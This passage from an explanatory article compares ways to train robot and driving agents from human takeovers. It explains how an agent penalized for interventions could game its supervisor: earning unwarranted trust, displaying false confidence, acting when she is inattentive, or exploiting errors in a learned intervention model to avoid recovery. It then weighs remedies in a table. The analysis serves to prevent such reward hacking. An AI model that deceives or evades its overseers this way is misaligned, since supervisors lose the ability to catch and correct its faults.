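A scheduler chooses between that policy and two helpers, with a penalty for using a helper. If it overestimated the helpers, it could keep choosing them even after the policy had improved, so the system regularly makes the robot work unaided and measures its progress along a demonstrated path. On one task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

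With these systems, a robot could exploit errors in the model instead. A robot that raises its estimated progress without getting closer to finishing would avoid UniIntervene's recovery policy, much as a reassuring robot avoids a human takeover. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated estimate can trigger recovery too early or too late. Whether training teaches the policy to exploit such errors depends on the reward. AIM's policy learns only by imitation, and UniIntervene++ trains its policy on the task reward without penalizing it for assistance, so neither directly rewards the policy for exploiting the model's errors. UniIntervene's stated objective still includes a penalty for human interventions, which gives its policy some incentive to avoid them.

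A fixed model at least doesn't become less strict after a run of successes, and a trainer can test it repeatedly on the same recordings. But if it was trained on takeovers by a trusting supervisor, it may miss the same problems she missed.

### Imitating the corrections

The last option is to stop rewarding the absence of takeovers. The agent simply learns to do what the supervisor did when she took over. Cai and colleagues train their policy this way, by minimizing

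average of (agent's action − expert's action)²

over the steps the expert controlled. Steps without a takeover don't enter the formula, so the agent earns nothing by winning trust, sounding confident or waiting until she looks away.

The supervisor's trust still affects what the agent learns. The trusting supervisor from the first example would give the agent less than a third as many corrections as the wary one, and the agent keeps whatever faults she misses. But the training no longer pushes it to make her miss more. That pressure returns if the trainer also trains the agent to imitate its own steps that she didn't challenge, on the grounds that she approved them.

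Imitation can greatly reduce performance. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a robot policy that imitated 20 demonstrations per task succeeded 54% of the time, against 81% for HIL-SERL. It picked up an eggplant in 95% of attempts but inserted a memory module in only 10%, against 85% for HIL-SERL. These results overstate how much performance is lost by imitating corrections, because the robot saw only demonstrations recorded in advance. AIM's driving results suggest that imitation can come close to the expert's performance if the agent asks for corrections at the right moments.

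An agent that copies an expert's corrections has little chance of doing better than the expert, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections are often poor. RLIF learns from the timing of takeovers instead, so the agent gains from being trusted. A trainer with skilled supervisors can use their corrections and ignore the timing. If the supervisors are unskilled, a task reward backed by independent checks looks like the better choice.

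### How the remedies compare

None of these studies trained an agent under a takeover penalty with real supervisors and then measured whether a remedy reduced unwarranted trust. The middle columns are therefore based mostly on the calculations and arguments above.

| Remedy | Unwarranted trust | Displays of confidence | Low attention | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize failures found by review | Blocked if the penalty is large enough | Blocked unless the display also fools reviewers | Blocked if review covers unwatched periods | Calculation; rewarding correctness made Wen and colleagues' models less misleading |
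| Relabel takeovers by need | Weakened; blocked if unprevented failures cost as much | Same | Same | Calculation; unstable labels in a related task |
| Correct for estimated trust | Weakened | Open if the display works without raising measured trust | Open unless attention is estimated too | Supervisor models only |
| Reward calibrated trust | Blocked if trust and reliability are measured well | Open | Open | Proposal and calculation |
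| Shorten the horizon | Blocked when built for later tasks | Open | Open | Language-model and grid experiments on other kinds of reward hacking |
| Add a potential-based trust reward | Open, possibly worse | Open | Open | Simulation without people |
| Let a learned model decide | Mostly blocked | Blocked for people, open for errors in the model | Mostly blocked | Simulated experts (AIM); real robot arms (UniIntervene, UniIntervene++) |
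| Imitate corrections only | No incentive, but missed faults remain | Same | Same | Simulated experts and real robots, with a wide range of success rates |
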